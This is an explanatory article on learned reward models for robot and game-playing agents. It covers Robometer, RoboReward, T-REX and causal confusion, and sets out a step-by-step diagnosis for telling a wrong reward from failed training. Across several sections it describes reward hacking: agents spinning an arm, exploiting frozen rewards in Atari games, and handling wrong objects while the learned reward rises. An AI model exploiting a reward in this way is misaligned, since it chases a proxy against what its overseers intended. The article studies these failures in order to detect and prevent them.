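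The agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.59 without pairs of different quality, to 0.56 without pairs of different tasks, and to 0.48 without the rewound videos. The rewound videos made the largest difference, but they supply falling progress labels as well as comparisons.

In a simulated test, the agreement was much higher, at 0.92. But the failures in both that test and the training data came from adding random noise to successful demonstrations. The new scenes are a harder and more realistic test.

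Robometer's preference output picked the better video in 82.5% of pairs that differed in quality and 97.6% of pairs that showed different tasks. An older method, in which GPT-5 mini compares only the final frames, scored 55.5% and 65.1%. This baseline is weak because a final frame often doesn't show how the robot got there.

### RoboReward's grade for the whole attempt

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the simpler job of giving one grade at the end of an attempt, from 1 for no progress to 5 for a perfectly completed task. They chose five grades after an experiment on three simulated tasks, in which robots trained with a learned yes-or-no reward did clearly worse than with grades. A continuous score worked about as well as grades, but people find grades easier to assign consistently.

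Lee and colleagues took most of their videos from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot demonstrations. All of these videos showed successes, so the researchers made failures from them in two ways. The first was to keep the video and change the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot, the video gets partial credit for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot moved the pepper, but no credit for an instruction to clean the pot. The second was to keep the instruction and cut the video off early. A vision-language model then filtered out examples whose grade didn't fit. The researchers added natural successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies at several sites, bringing the total to 45,072 training examples.

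On 2,831 test videos with human-checked grades, the larger of two RoboReward models was off by 0.67 grades on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, the best general model tested.

Removing the artificial failures from training raised the smaller model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45. But on the natural attempts from RoboArena, the error was about 0.80 either way, so the benefit appeared only on test videos that included failures made by the same procedure as the training failures. Lee and colleagues point out that RoboArena uses a single type of robot and that other robots need broader coverage. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't show whether artificial failures help with natural ones on those other robots.

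They then used the larger model to train a physical WidowX arm on two tasks that were new to the model. Over 20 trials, its success rate rose from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. When a person judged each attempt, the arm reached 75% and 90%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, the arm reached 10% and 45%.

A grade for the whole attempt gives little guidance about individual moments within it. On RRM-Bench-1K, a set of test videos published with *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting setbacks.

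### Training robots with Robometer

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model and other methods on several robots. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Use of the reward | Robot and tasks | Robometer | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by trial and error | Franka arm: move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 85% success | 55% (RoboReward) |
| The same, in two stages | Franka arm: put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 70% success | 20% (RoboReward) |
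| Learning from stored recordings | SO-101 arm: put bread in an oven; put a bowl on a plate | 2.4 times the alternative's success rate | RoboReward or a reward only for success |
| Choosing recordings to imitate | Two-armed Trossen robot: stir a pot; open a drawer | 4.5 times the alternative's success rate | Best of three other selection methods |
| Detecting failures | Franka arm: 100 attempts at seven tasks | F1 score of 0.81 | 0.74 (RoboReward) |

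The F1 score combines the share of failures that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

In both trial-and-error tests, the robot started from π₀, a general robot policy that succeeded 20% of the time. It practised the bowl task for about 40 minutes. The reward model also determined when an attempt had succeeded. During training on the bowl task, RoboReward identified success wrongly 45 times and correctly 6 times, often giving the maximum score when the robot had moved the wrong object. All 18 of Robometer's success judgments were correct. A false success rewards the wrong behaviour and ends the attempt before the robot can do better.

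The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which learned to grade finished attempts but here had to grade unfinished ones. The difference on the bowl task, 17 successes against 11, could also be partly chance, though the 14 against 4 on the two-stage task is more convincing. Part of Robometer's advantage comes from its larger dataset. In the new scenes, its agreement with the quality ranking was 0.64 when it trained on all its data and 0.55 when it trained on RoboReward's data, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward.

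Liang and colleagues also had to correct the learned reward by hand. Progress is never negative, so a robot could keep collecting reward by stopping just short of completion. They subtracted 1 from the reward at every step before success, so that finishing sooner gives a higher total reward. T-REX's sigmoid created a similar incentive to prolong an attempt.

### Comparing moments and correcting grades

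Event2Reward compares moments within an attempt instead of whole attempts. It beat Robometer on the physical insertion tasks described earlier. Nie and colleagues also adapted both reward models to the same recordings and tested them on 40 simulated tasks. Average success was 63% with Event2Reward, 48% with Robometer and 44% with a reward only for completing the task. Event2Reward used a newer base model, which may explain part of its lead.

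That doesn't explain why preferences between whole attempts added nothing to time labels in the controlled test described earlier, because that test used the same base model as Robometer. On two other simulated tasks, however, Liang and colleagues found that policies learned faster from the full Robometer reward than from versions without comparisons or without failed recordings. One study covered two tasks and the other four, so it is too early to say how much such preferences help a robot learn, though they clearly help to rank attempts.

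*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to correct grades. GPT-5 mini graded attempts and also compared them in pairs, and the two kinds of label contradicted each other in 20% of pairs. The method keeps the comparisons, which agreed better with human judgement, and changes the grades as little as possible to fit them. Suppose four attempts, ranked from worst to best by the comparisons, have grades of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two grades are in the wrong order, so both become their average, 2.5, which rounds to 3. The corrected grades are 1, 3, 3 and 5. If the comparisons are right, this averaging can't increase the total squared error of the grades, though the rounding might.

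The resulting model judged 83% of pairs of attempts correctly, compared with 58% for a RoboReward model of the same size. A version with uncorrected grades reached 82%, so almost all of this gain came from training on comparisons. The correction mainly made the model's grades more consistent with its own comparisons.

### What carries over from T-REX

These models still use comparisons because it is easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each exactly, and they still learn from bad attempts. But T-REX had to generalise to better behaviour at one task, while Robometer has to generalise to new tasks, rooms and robots. Robometer's progress labels stop at 1 for any success, and most of its pairs set a success against a failure, another task or a rewound video, so it gets little training in telling a neat fold from a sloppy one. A robot trained with it can become much more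 reliable than the policy it started from, but gets little extra reward for doing the task better than the demonstrators did.

The models also depend much more on pretraining than T-REX, which learned to interpret Atari screens from 12 demonstrations per game. When Liang and colleagues replaced Robometer's vision-language model with a smaller network that received only ready-made image and text features, agreement with the quality ranking fell from 0.64 to 0.01, even with a million training recordings.

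Video leaves out information that a simulator's state contains. A camera can show that a cup has fallen but not that a grip is about to fail, and Liang and colleagues warn that their model may miss such problems until they become visible. The theory of half-space constraints doesn't apply here because it requires known features, so nobody can calculate how much a million video comparisons narrow down the reward.

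### The case for recording failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that reward models score robot behaviour too highly because they are trained on too few failures. Most robot datasets are made for imitation learning, which needs good examples, so their builders filter out the bad ones. A reward model trained on the rest learns to recognise signs of progress, such as a hand approaching a lid, but not the mistakes that spoil the result.

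Three reward models were compared with human rankings of physical robots' attempts from RoboArena. The first was trained on successful videos and artificially altered copies of them, the second was GPT-5 with a suitable prompt, and the third was a vision-language model trained on progress labels. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%.

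Individual videos give better evidence that the models' rewards are too high than poor ranking does, since poor ranking could come from errors in both directions. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another, two of the models kept raising the reward while nuts spilled off a plate. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a similar problem during training, where an agent earned more and more reward from an untuned vision-language model for a nut-assembly task that it never completed.

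Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GPT-5's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and frame-by-frame rewards for those videos improved it by about 10% on the hardest ones. The descriptions came from people's comments on the same tasks, so the gains may be smaller for tasks whose failures nobody has recorded. The researchers also didn't train a robot on the improved rewards. Robometer's improvement from 0.54 to 0.64 with failed recordings is stronger evidence because it comes from actual training, although some of the improvement may come from having more data.

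Tian and colleagues argue that although vision-language models have been trained on plenty of accidents from the internet, this material rarely shows which robot behaviours people would reject. They also argue that cameras' inability to capture force or touch can't be the whole explanation, because people can judge these attempts without feeling the forces either.

The difficulty of collecting failures is a more serious problem. A language model can produce thousands of bad answers quickly without breaking anything. Each robot failure takes real time, may damage the robot or its surroundings, and requires someone to reset the scene. Deliberately making a robot behave dangerously around people would be hard to justify. Tian and colleagues therefore want laboratories and companies to start by keeping the failures that happen anyway, and to use simulators to produce more. A new task may not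 need much data, since Event2Reward adapted to each physical task with five successful and five imperfect attempts.

Even a large collection of past failures won't contain every mistake a robot makes while maximising the reward. In *CriticHack* (2026), training a policy on a fixed learned reward could increase both the policy's successes and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

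## Telling a wrong reward from failed training

When an agent trained on a learned reward does badly, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed. The reward signal may also be too weak. In that case, the reward ranks attempts correctly, but everything the agent does early in training earns nearly the same amount, so the agent has little to learn from.

Watching an agent doesn't show whether its reward is wrong or its training failed. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives an example from a teaching tool in which an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid. The agent earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step, and falling into a pit ends the attempt. When Jueng set the reward for the pit to 5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten runs. The cause was failed training, though Jueng first thought the reward was wrong. The best policy under this reward still goes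 to the goal, because walking there has a discounted return of 6.38, compared with about 4.0 for walking into the nearest pit. But the agent kept falling into pits, which ended its attempts before it could learn what the goal was worth.

With a pit reward of 20, the agent again ended up in a pit in all ten runs. This time the pit had a return of 16.86, so the agent was doing what the reward function made best. The best policy changes from going to the goal to going to a pit when the pit's reward passes 7.77.

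Jueng could calculate the best policy because the grid has only 25 cells. This is usually impossible for a robot or an Atari game, so the procedure below compares the agent with behaviour already known to be good, which gives much of the same information.

### Step 1: check the ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out trajectory pairs that the learned reward orders correctly. The pairs should come from trajectories the network has never seen. T-REX cuts thousands of clips from 12 demonstrations, so new clips from the same 12 would be a very easy test. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses 60 held-out trajectories, which give 1,770 test pairs.

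If accuracy is low on both the training pairs and the held-out pairs, the network hasn't learned the ranking, perhaps because the labels contradict each other. If it is low only on the held-out pairs, the network has overfitted. In both cases it makes sense to repair the reward before looking at the agent.

But a poor fit can still be harmless. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that the loss of their reward network for Enduro stayed more than four times above its lowest possible value. Cars in Enduro earn points continuously, so two almost identical clips could differ by a single point, and the simulated judge preferred the higher-scoring one. The network missed many of these differences but learned that crashes are bad, and the agent played well. Checking which pairs the network gets wrong can therefore help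 show whether a poor fit matters.

High accuracy on the test pairs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent may behave unlike anything in them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one reward model ordered 76% of pairs correctly when the answers came from an existing dataset, but only 59% when they came from the language model it was supposed to train. If possible, some of the test pairs should show the agent's own attempts.

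### Step 2: compare learned returns

The next step is to record attempts by the badly behaved agent and a known good agent, and to score both with the learned reward. If the bad agent has the higher average learned return, the reward is wrong. The algorithm optimised the reward it was given, and further training would reinforce the bad behaviour.

Tien and colleagues did this for three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They added random actions to an expert policy to get attempts of varying quality, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of attempts for each task. They then trained one agent on the learned reward (the "bad" agent in the table) and another on the true reward (the "good" agent), for a million steps each.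 The table shows averages over three runs.

| Task | Ranking accuracy | Learned return: bad agent | Learned return: good agent | True return: bad agent | True return: good agent | Success: bad agent | Success: good agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

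All three rewards passed the first step easily and failed this one. The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun at high speed, which earned a learned return of 45.0, while reaching for the target earned 3.4. Under the true reward, reaching for the target scores higher. Tien and colleagues call this combination of low test error and a bad policy after optimising the reward *reward misidentification*. In Feeding, the bad agent still succeeded in 60% of its attempts.

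The comparison proves only that the good agent's behaviour isn't the best under the learned reward. Some other good behaviour might score higher than either agent's. But once the algorithm has found a bad behaviour that outscores the good agent, there is no particular reason to expect further training to lead to a good one.

If the bad agent scores *lower*, training fell short, because the algorithm missed behaviour that scores higher. The reward may still be wrong, though. Suppose the learned reward gives the robot arm 6 for waving beside the target, 10 for touching it and 15 for hammering on the table. An agent that only waves has failed to maximise the reward, but a better algorithm would learn to hammer on the table rather than touch the target.

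Tien and colleagues also ran the comparison on HalfCheetah with three amounts of training data. Each row uses a different learned reward, so only the two learned returns within a row can be compared.

| Training pairs | Held-out accuracy | Learned return: agent trained on it | Learned return: good agent | True return: agent trained on it | True return: good agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 97.1% | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 | 3,447 |
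| 7,140 | 99.3% | 684 | 676 | 2,968 | 3,447 |
| 52,326 | 99.7% | 191 | 816 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

With 780 pairs, the reward was wrong. With 7,140, the two agents' learned returns were too close to rank them. With 52,326, the good agent's learned return was far higher, so the reward ranked the two agents correctly and the training had failed. Someone who looked only at the true returns would have concluded that the most data produced the worst reward.

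The comparison should use the reward that the agent received, including any added penalties and rescaling. T-REX's Atari agents, for example, received the network's output after a sigmoid. Suppose one attempt has raw rewards of 10 and 0, and another has 3 and 3. The first has the higher raw total, 10 against 6, but after the sigmoid the totals are about 1.50 and 1.91. A network can therefore rank attempts correctly while the agent trains on a reward that reverses the order.

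Recording the learned return during training also helps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists a rising reward with falling task performance as the sign of a bad reward. A reward that never changes, with no error message, suggests a fault in how the software components connect. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures similarly for robots that learn from a video model's estimates of progress. In some tasks the model predicted high progress although the robot failed, and in others the reward stayed low and the policy never began to improve.

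An average score can hide a specific fault. In *CriticHack*, the reward model still separated successes from failures overall while the policy handled the wrong object more and more often. Each common type of failure should therefore get its own score.

### Step 3: train on the true reward

If the good agent has the higher learned return, the next step is to test whether the algorithm can learn the task at all. This means training a new agent on the true reward and keeping everything else the same, including the algorithm, its settings, and the number of steps and runs. If this agent also fails, the training needs to be fixed before it makes sense to collect more rankings.

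The good agents in Tien and colleagues' main experiments provide the result of this test. They succeeded in 83% to 99% of attempts, so a million steps were enough to learn the tasks.

The same test complicates their diagnosis of HalfCheetah. They blame the poor result with 52,326 pairs on the reinforcement learning, and expect better settings and more training to fix it. But an agent trained on the true reward reached a return of 3,447. If it had the same algorithm and the same million steps, as in the main experiments, the algorithm was good enough for the task. The learned reward may have ranked behaviour correctly and still been harder to learn from than the true reward.

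The number of training steps has to match because on some tasks an agent trains for a long time before it starts to score. When Brown and colleagues made their Enduro demonstrations, PPO scored nothing on the game's own reward for the first 3,000 updates. If an agent trained on a learned reward for fewer updates than that, its low score would look like evidence against the reward, even if the agent only needed more training.

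The choice of algorithm can matter just as much. Ibarz and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons in much the same way as Christiano and colleagues, but trained the agent with DQN, which estimates the value of each action, instead of A3C, which adjusts the policy directly. Their agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, compared with 0 for the earlier agent, but 3,000 in Beam Rider, compared with 10,000. Each system learned its own reward, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference, but differences this large are a reason not to judge a reward by one algorithm's results.

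Ibarz and colleagues also compared their agents, which were trained on a learned reward, with agents trained on the game score. Their agents scored 35,000 points in Hero, compared with 106,000 for agents trained on the game score, and 500 in Seaquest, compared with 12,400. In Pong and Private Eye, their agents scored higher. The researchers warn that the comparison is uneven, because their judgements covered less than 1% of what the agent experienced.

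Seaquest also shows that the set-up can be at fault. The player commands a submarine that must surface for air, but the agents never learned to do so. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the signal that a game was over with a small penalty, and the agents gained more from the extra shooting time under water than they lost to the penalty.

If a task has no full true reward, a simple success signal can replace it, such as 1 when the gripper touches the target and 0 otherwise. But an agent that never succeeds by chance always receives 0 and learns nothing, so the test provides little evidence about the algorithm. The signal works better for an agent that already succeeds occasionally.

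### When the signal is too weak

If the good agent has the higher learned return, but the algorithm learns the task from the true reward and not from the learned one, a weak signal is a likely explanation. Razin and colleagues measure the signal's strength by the *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over the current policy's outputs. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two such outputs drawn at random, so it depends on the gaps between rewards and not just their order, which is all that ranking accuracy measures.

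They proved that low variance slows learning when a policy follows the gradient of its expected reward. The time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3).

The bound applies to both the learned reward and the true one. When the variance is low, the gradient is close to zero, and the proof shows that the gradient can't recover quickly.

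Suppose a beginner's attempts with the robot arm stop forty centimetres from the target half the time and thirty centimetres from it the other half. A learned reward gives these attempts 0.50 and 0.51 respectively. The order is right, but the variance is only 0.01²/4 = 0.000025. If the reward gave them 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the variance would be 0.09, or 3,600 times as large. The minimum time in the theorem would then be shorter by a factor of about 15, roughly the cube root of 3,600.

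A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that makes learning arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. Learning is slow with the accurate reward because it gives nearly the same value to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, and its larger differences are among outputs that almost never occur. Accuracy still matters, because an inaccurate reward is easier to exploit in the long run.

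In their experiments, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on several reward models, and used a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward. To make a perfectly accurate reward with a weak signal, they took the true reward and shrank the gaps between answers without changing their order. After they put all the rewards on a common scale, this one had a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ordered only 59% to 66% of Pythia's own answers correctly. The true reward still rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with the ordinary ones.

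Variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the model's own answers correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of them built to make accuracy look bad, so the exact numbers mean little. The slow learning under a perfect ranking is the more convincing result.

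The true reward also had a fairly low variance, 0.26, and one of the learned rewards worked better in the first couple of passes. If an agent fails on the true reward in step 3, the cause may therefore be a weak signal rather than a faulty algorithm.

To check for a weak signal, one can score a batch of the untrained agent's attempts with the learned reward and measure how much their returns vary. The variance has to be judged relative to the reward's scale, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without changing the ranking. The check is worth repeating whenever learning stalls, because the variance can fall during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case in which the initial variance was the higher of two but collapsed during training because the policy settled on a mediocre output.

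Razin and colleagues didn't test game-playing agents or robots, and their theorems assume exact gradients. Agents trained with PPO also learn from differences in return, so low reward variance probably harms their training too. But an agent that receives a reward at every step gets far more feedback than a language model that receives one reward for a whole answer, and no comparable measurements show how low the variance must be to do harm.

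### Step 4: train a new agent on the frozen reward

An agent that trains while people are still correcting its reward can do well because of earlier corrections that the final reward no longer reflects. To check for this, the relearning test freezes the learned reward and trains a new agent on it from scratch.

Ibarz and colleagues ran an early version of this test on nine Atari games. They froze the reward from their most successful run of each game and trained new agents on it for 50 million steps. The new agents didn't do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though they had a fully trained reward from the start. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, their returns under the learned reward rose dramatically while their game scores collapsed, so the cause was a wrong reward, not failed training. This kind of exploitation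 didn't last while people were still correcting the reward.

McKinney and colleagues devoted a study to this test. In their HalfCheetah experiment, a simulated judge compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips in 50 rounds. The clips came from a data-collecting agent, which trained on the current reward between rounds. The researchers varied that agent's total training from one million to eight million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

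With more training, the data-collecting agent performed better but new agents performed worse. Someone who judged the reward by how well the agent trained alongside it performed would have chosen the setting whose reward worked worst for new agents.

With eight million steps, the data-collecting agent soon ran well, so nearly all the clips showed good running. With one million, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward from the eight-million-step run overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a beginner. That could mean the reward was wrong or its signal was weak, and the relearning test alone can't show which. Comparing the new agents' learned returns with those of the data-collecting agent would help.

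The effect didn't appear in a simple 10 × 10 grid. There, the new agents did slightly better than the agents that had collected the data, and longer training didn't hurt them. The learned reward did, however, move further from the true one after 400,000 steps.

Another experiment used a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward by staying in the inside room. McKinney and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times, with 2,500 comparisons each, and calculated the new agent's policy directly from the learned reward. The new agent needed no training, so any bad result had to come from the learned reward.

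With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the data-collecting agent and almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. The data-collecting agent had spent most of its time inside, so the comparisons hardly covered the outside room. There the network sometimes gave high rewards for no reason, and new agents went to collect them. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its data-collecting counterpart. The five networks trained on different random samples of the data and tended to make different mistakes outside, so averaging lowered the mistaken high rewards. Averaging hardly changed the data-collecting agent's performance, so the problem could not be detected from that agent alone.

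These are simple environments, and the true reward in HalfCheetah is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging networks or training the data-collecting agent for less time may not help in harder tasks. The test itself has stronger support, since new agents also failed in three full Atari games.

T-REX freezes its reward before any agent trains, so its ordinary results are already relearning tests. New runs are still useful because they show whether a failure was bad luck, and runs with a different algorithm show whether the reward works only with PPO. But a reward can pass this test and still be wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks C above B. Every new agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes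 unreachable, they all go to C even though the user prefers B.

### T-REX's zero score in Hero

Brown and colleagues gave two explanations for the zero score in Hero: poor extrapolation, which would mean the reward was wrong, and the game's complexity, which could mean training failed. Their published data rule out some possibilities but don't distinguish between these two.

For step 1, the paper doesn't report accuracy on held-out pairs. The weak correlation between predicted and true returns is evidence against the learned reward, but the correlation was also weak in Q\*bert, where the agent still scored highly.

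Step 3 is partly done. The demonstrations came from a PPO agent that reached 13,235 points by learning from the game score, so the game isn't simply too hard for PPO. The relearning evidence also makes failed training less likely. The best of three runs scored zero, so one unlucky run can't explain the result, and the reward fitted to the workers' rankings did hardly better. But that reward came from the same 12 demonstrations and training set-up, so it could have failed for the same reason.

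A problem with the learned reward is therefore more likely than a general failure of PPO. In the study by Ibarz and colleagues, agents exploited a frozen reward in the same game, so a wrong reward is plausible here. But that reward was learned from different data, and a weak reward signal would also explain a score of zero.

Step 2 would do much to show whether the reward was wrong or training had failed, and it would take almost no work. Brown and colleagues had the reward network, the 13,235-point demonstration and recordings of the failed agent. If the failed agent's learned return per game was higher than the demonstration's, the reward was wrong. If it was lower, the next step would be to check how much an untrained agent's learned returns vary. The paper reports neither number.

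### Without a true reward

In all these experiments, the researchers had a true reward to check against. When people learn a reward because none exists, they need something else to check against at each step.

| Step | What it needs instead of a true reward |
|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | Human comparisons kept out of training, some of them showing the trained agent |
| Comparing learned returns | A person who can confirm that the agent is worse than the best demonstration |
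| Training on the true reward | A sensor or person that detects success, or a similar task with a known reward |
| Relearning test | A person who can compare the new agents with the original one, and the time to train them |

Comparing learned returns is the easiest step to keep because it needs only one good example, not a formula for good behaviour, and the top-ranked demonstration can serve as that example. If the agent does worse than that demonstration but has a higher learned return, the reward is wrong. Comparing attempts of different lengths needs care, because a reward that is always positive favours the longer one. The comparison doesn't help when the agent is better than every demonstration but still not good enough, so someone would have to produce a better example.

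Training on a substitute for the true reward is the hardest check to run, particularly on a physical robot, where each new agent needs hours of practice. A similar task in a simulator can show that the software and settings work, but not that they suit the real task. For benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a reward to a large set of human data and treating it as the true reward when testing rewards learned from less data.

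Held-out comparisons can't reveal whether human judges favoured the wrong behaviour, because a reward network could predict their judgements perfectly and still train the agent on the wrong task. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, judges of Montezuma's Revenge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Whoever decides whether the trained agent is worse than the best demonstration should therefore know what the task is for and watch whole attempts instead of the short clips that the judges saw.

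## Why a reward that ranks correctly can still mislead

Tien and colleagues learned rewards that ordered more than 92% of held-out pairs correctly in Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching, yet the agents trained on those rewards behaved badly. The main cause was *causal confusion*, in which a reward network relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the training data but doesn't make it good.

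The clearest case is feeding, where the spoon approaches the person's mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings. The true reward rises as the spoon gets closer, whichever side of the mouth it is on. The learned reward instead relied on the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth, which is negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The following example simplifies this to one direction of movement.

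| Position of the spoon | True reward (minus the distance) | Learned reward (signed difference) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | 20 |

The learned and true rewards are identical in front of the mouth, so the learned reward correctly ranks every pair of attempts that stay there. But it gives an agent no incentive to stop at the mouth. As the spoon moves on behind the person's head, the learned return keeps rising while the true return falls.

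In the Reacher recordings, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, and the learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But an arm can spin much faster than any in the recordings. Suppose reaching the target earns 3 and each unit of speed earns 0.1. At a speed of 5, the bonus is 0.5, but at 100 it is 10, so spinning earns more than reaching the target.

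Even if an error in the learned reward affects few of the recordings, it can matter a lot in training, because the agent learns to repeat any behaviour whose reward is too high. If the reward is too low, the agent only misses an opportunity.

### Five factors that affect the learned reward

Tien and colleagues changed several parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered.

Irrelevant inputs can make a learned reward misleading. The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the motor torques, but the reward network also received eight other numbers, including the joints' angles and speeds. Removing all eight improved the agent drastically, and its performance fell almost linearly with the number kept. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help. The network misused a relevant input, the difference between the spoon and mouth positions.

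Larger reward networks did not reliably help. Results improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset, 52,326 pairs. In Reacher with the same number of pairs, increasing the size helped at first, but the largest network did worse than the smallest. With only 780 pairs, larger networks tended to do worse, as one would expect from overfitting.

The researchers studied noise by comparing a perfect simulated judge with four imperfect ones. One chose according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to the early part of each attempt, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and one picked the wrong attempt 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high, but the agents' performance fell sharply. The Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, yet collecting more comparisons from it seemed to make the agent worse. T-REX, by contrast, tolerated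 about 15% wrong pairs on Hopper.

Hiding relevant information caused the clearest failure. In Feeding, the researchers removed the inputs that describe the food. The agent trained on the resulting reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in only 4% of attempts. With those inputs, the learned reward led to 97% success (compared with 60% in the main experiment, perhaps because the reward network was larger). An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from the reward network, which couldn't learn what counted as success without those inputs.

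The Itch Scratching task remained unsolved even with more data, a larger network, perfect preferences, and inputs that included everything relevant and nothing else. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. Although the network's inputs contained enough information to work this out, training on the learned reward still failed to produce scratching until the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch. Performance then rose sharply. The researchers suspect that the network tends to learn simple correlations that hold throughout an attempt rather than a rule that combines several inputs and applies only at certain moments.

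### Accuracy and distance from the training data

Test accuracy was a poor predictor of how well these rewards would work. In Reacher, increasing the number of training pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the agent's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently, rewards with 92% to 94% accuracy produced agents with returns between −6,272 and −747, compared with 179 for a good agent. In the noise experiments, some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy worked worse than rewards that were learned from less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

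Accuracy wasn't always misleading. In Feeding, it rose from 89.1% to 97.6% as the dataset grew, and the success rate rose from 6% to 60%.

Tien and colleagues also measured how far the optimised behaviour had moved from the training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in 50 recordings of the optimised behaviour from those in 50 recordings from the training data. They used its outputs to estimate the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* in both directions, then added the two estimates. The sum is zero if the two sets have the same distribution and grows as they become easier to distinguish.

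| Factor | Task | Divergence with the factor | Divergence without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant inputs | Itch Scratching | 18.7 | 8.6 |
| Irrelevant inputs | Feeding | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Noisy judge | Feeding | 13.2 | 4.7 |
| Noisy judge | Reacher, 7,140 pairs | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| Noisy judge | Reacher, 52,326 pairs | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Food hidden from the reward | Feeding | 45.7 | 4.7 |
| No direct scratch signal | Itch Scratching | 15.6 | 8.6 |

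The divergence was usually larger when the reward was worse, and the difference was greatest when the food was hidden. The two exceptions show that a reward can be wrong even when the divergence is small. A sound reward can also produce a large divergence, because an agent has to behave differently from its demonstrations to outperform them.

Two comparisons with the true reward show how the test data can mislead. Both use EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores scale and potential shaping. A lower distance is better. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but farther from it on the states that agents visited during training (0.707 against 0.598). A reward learned from noisy preferences in Feeding showed the same reversal, though the differences were small.

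### How a small error can cause a large regret

*Regret* is the true return that an agent loses by following its policy instead of the best one. It can be high even when test error is low. Test error is an average over the recordings, so an error in rare behaviour hardly affects it, but an agent trained on the learned reward may do only that behaviour.

Suppose a robot arm can touch the target, stop short of it or hammer on the table. Touching has a true return of 1, and the other two have 0. Out of 1,000 recordings, 500 show touching, 499 show stopping short and one shows hammering. The learned reward is correct except that it gives hammering a return of 2. Its average error is 2/1,000 = 0.002, and a random pair includes the hammering recording only 0.2% of the time, so ranking accuracy is at least 99.8%. But an agent trained on this reward learns to hammer, which earns a true return of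 0 instead of 1, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

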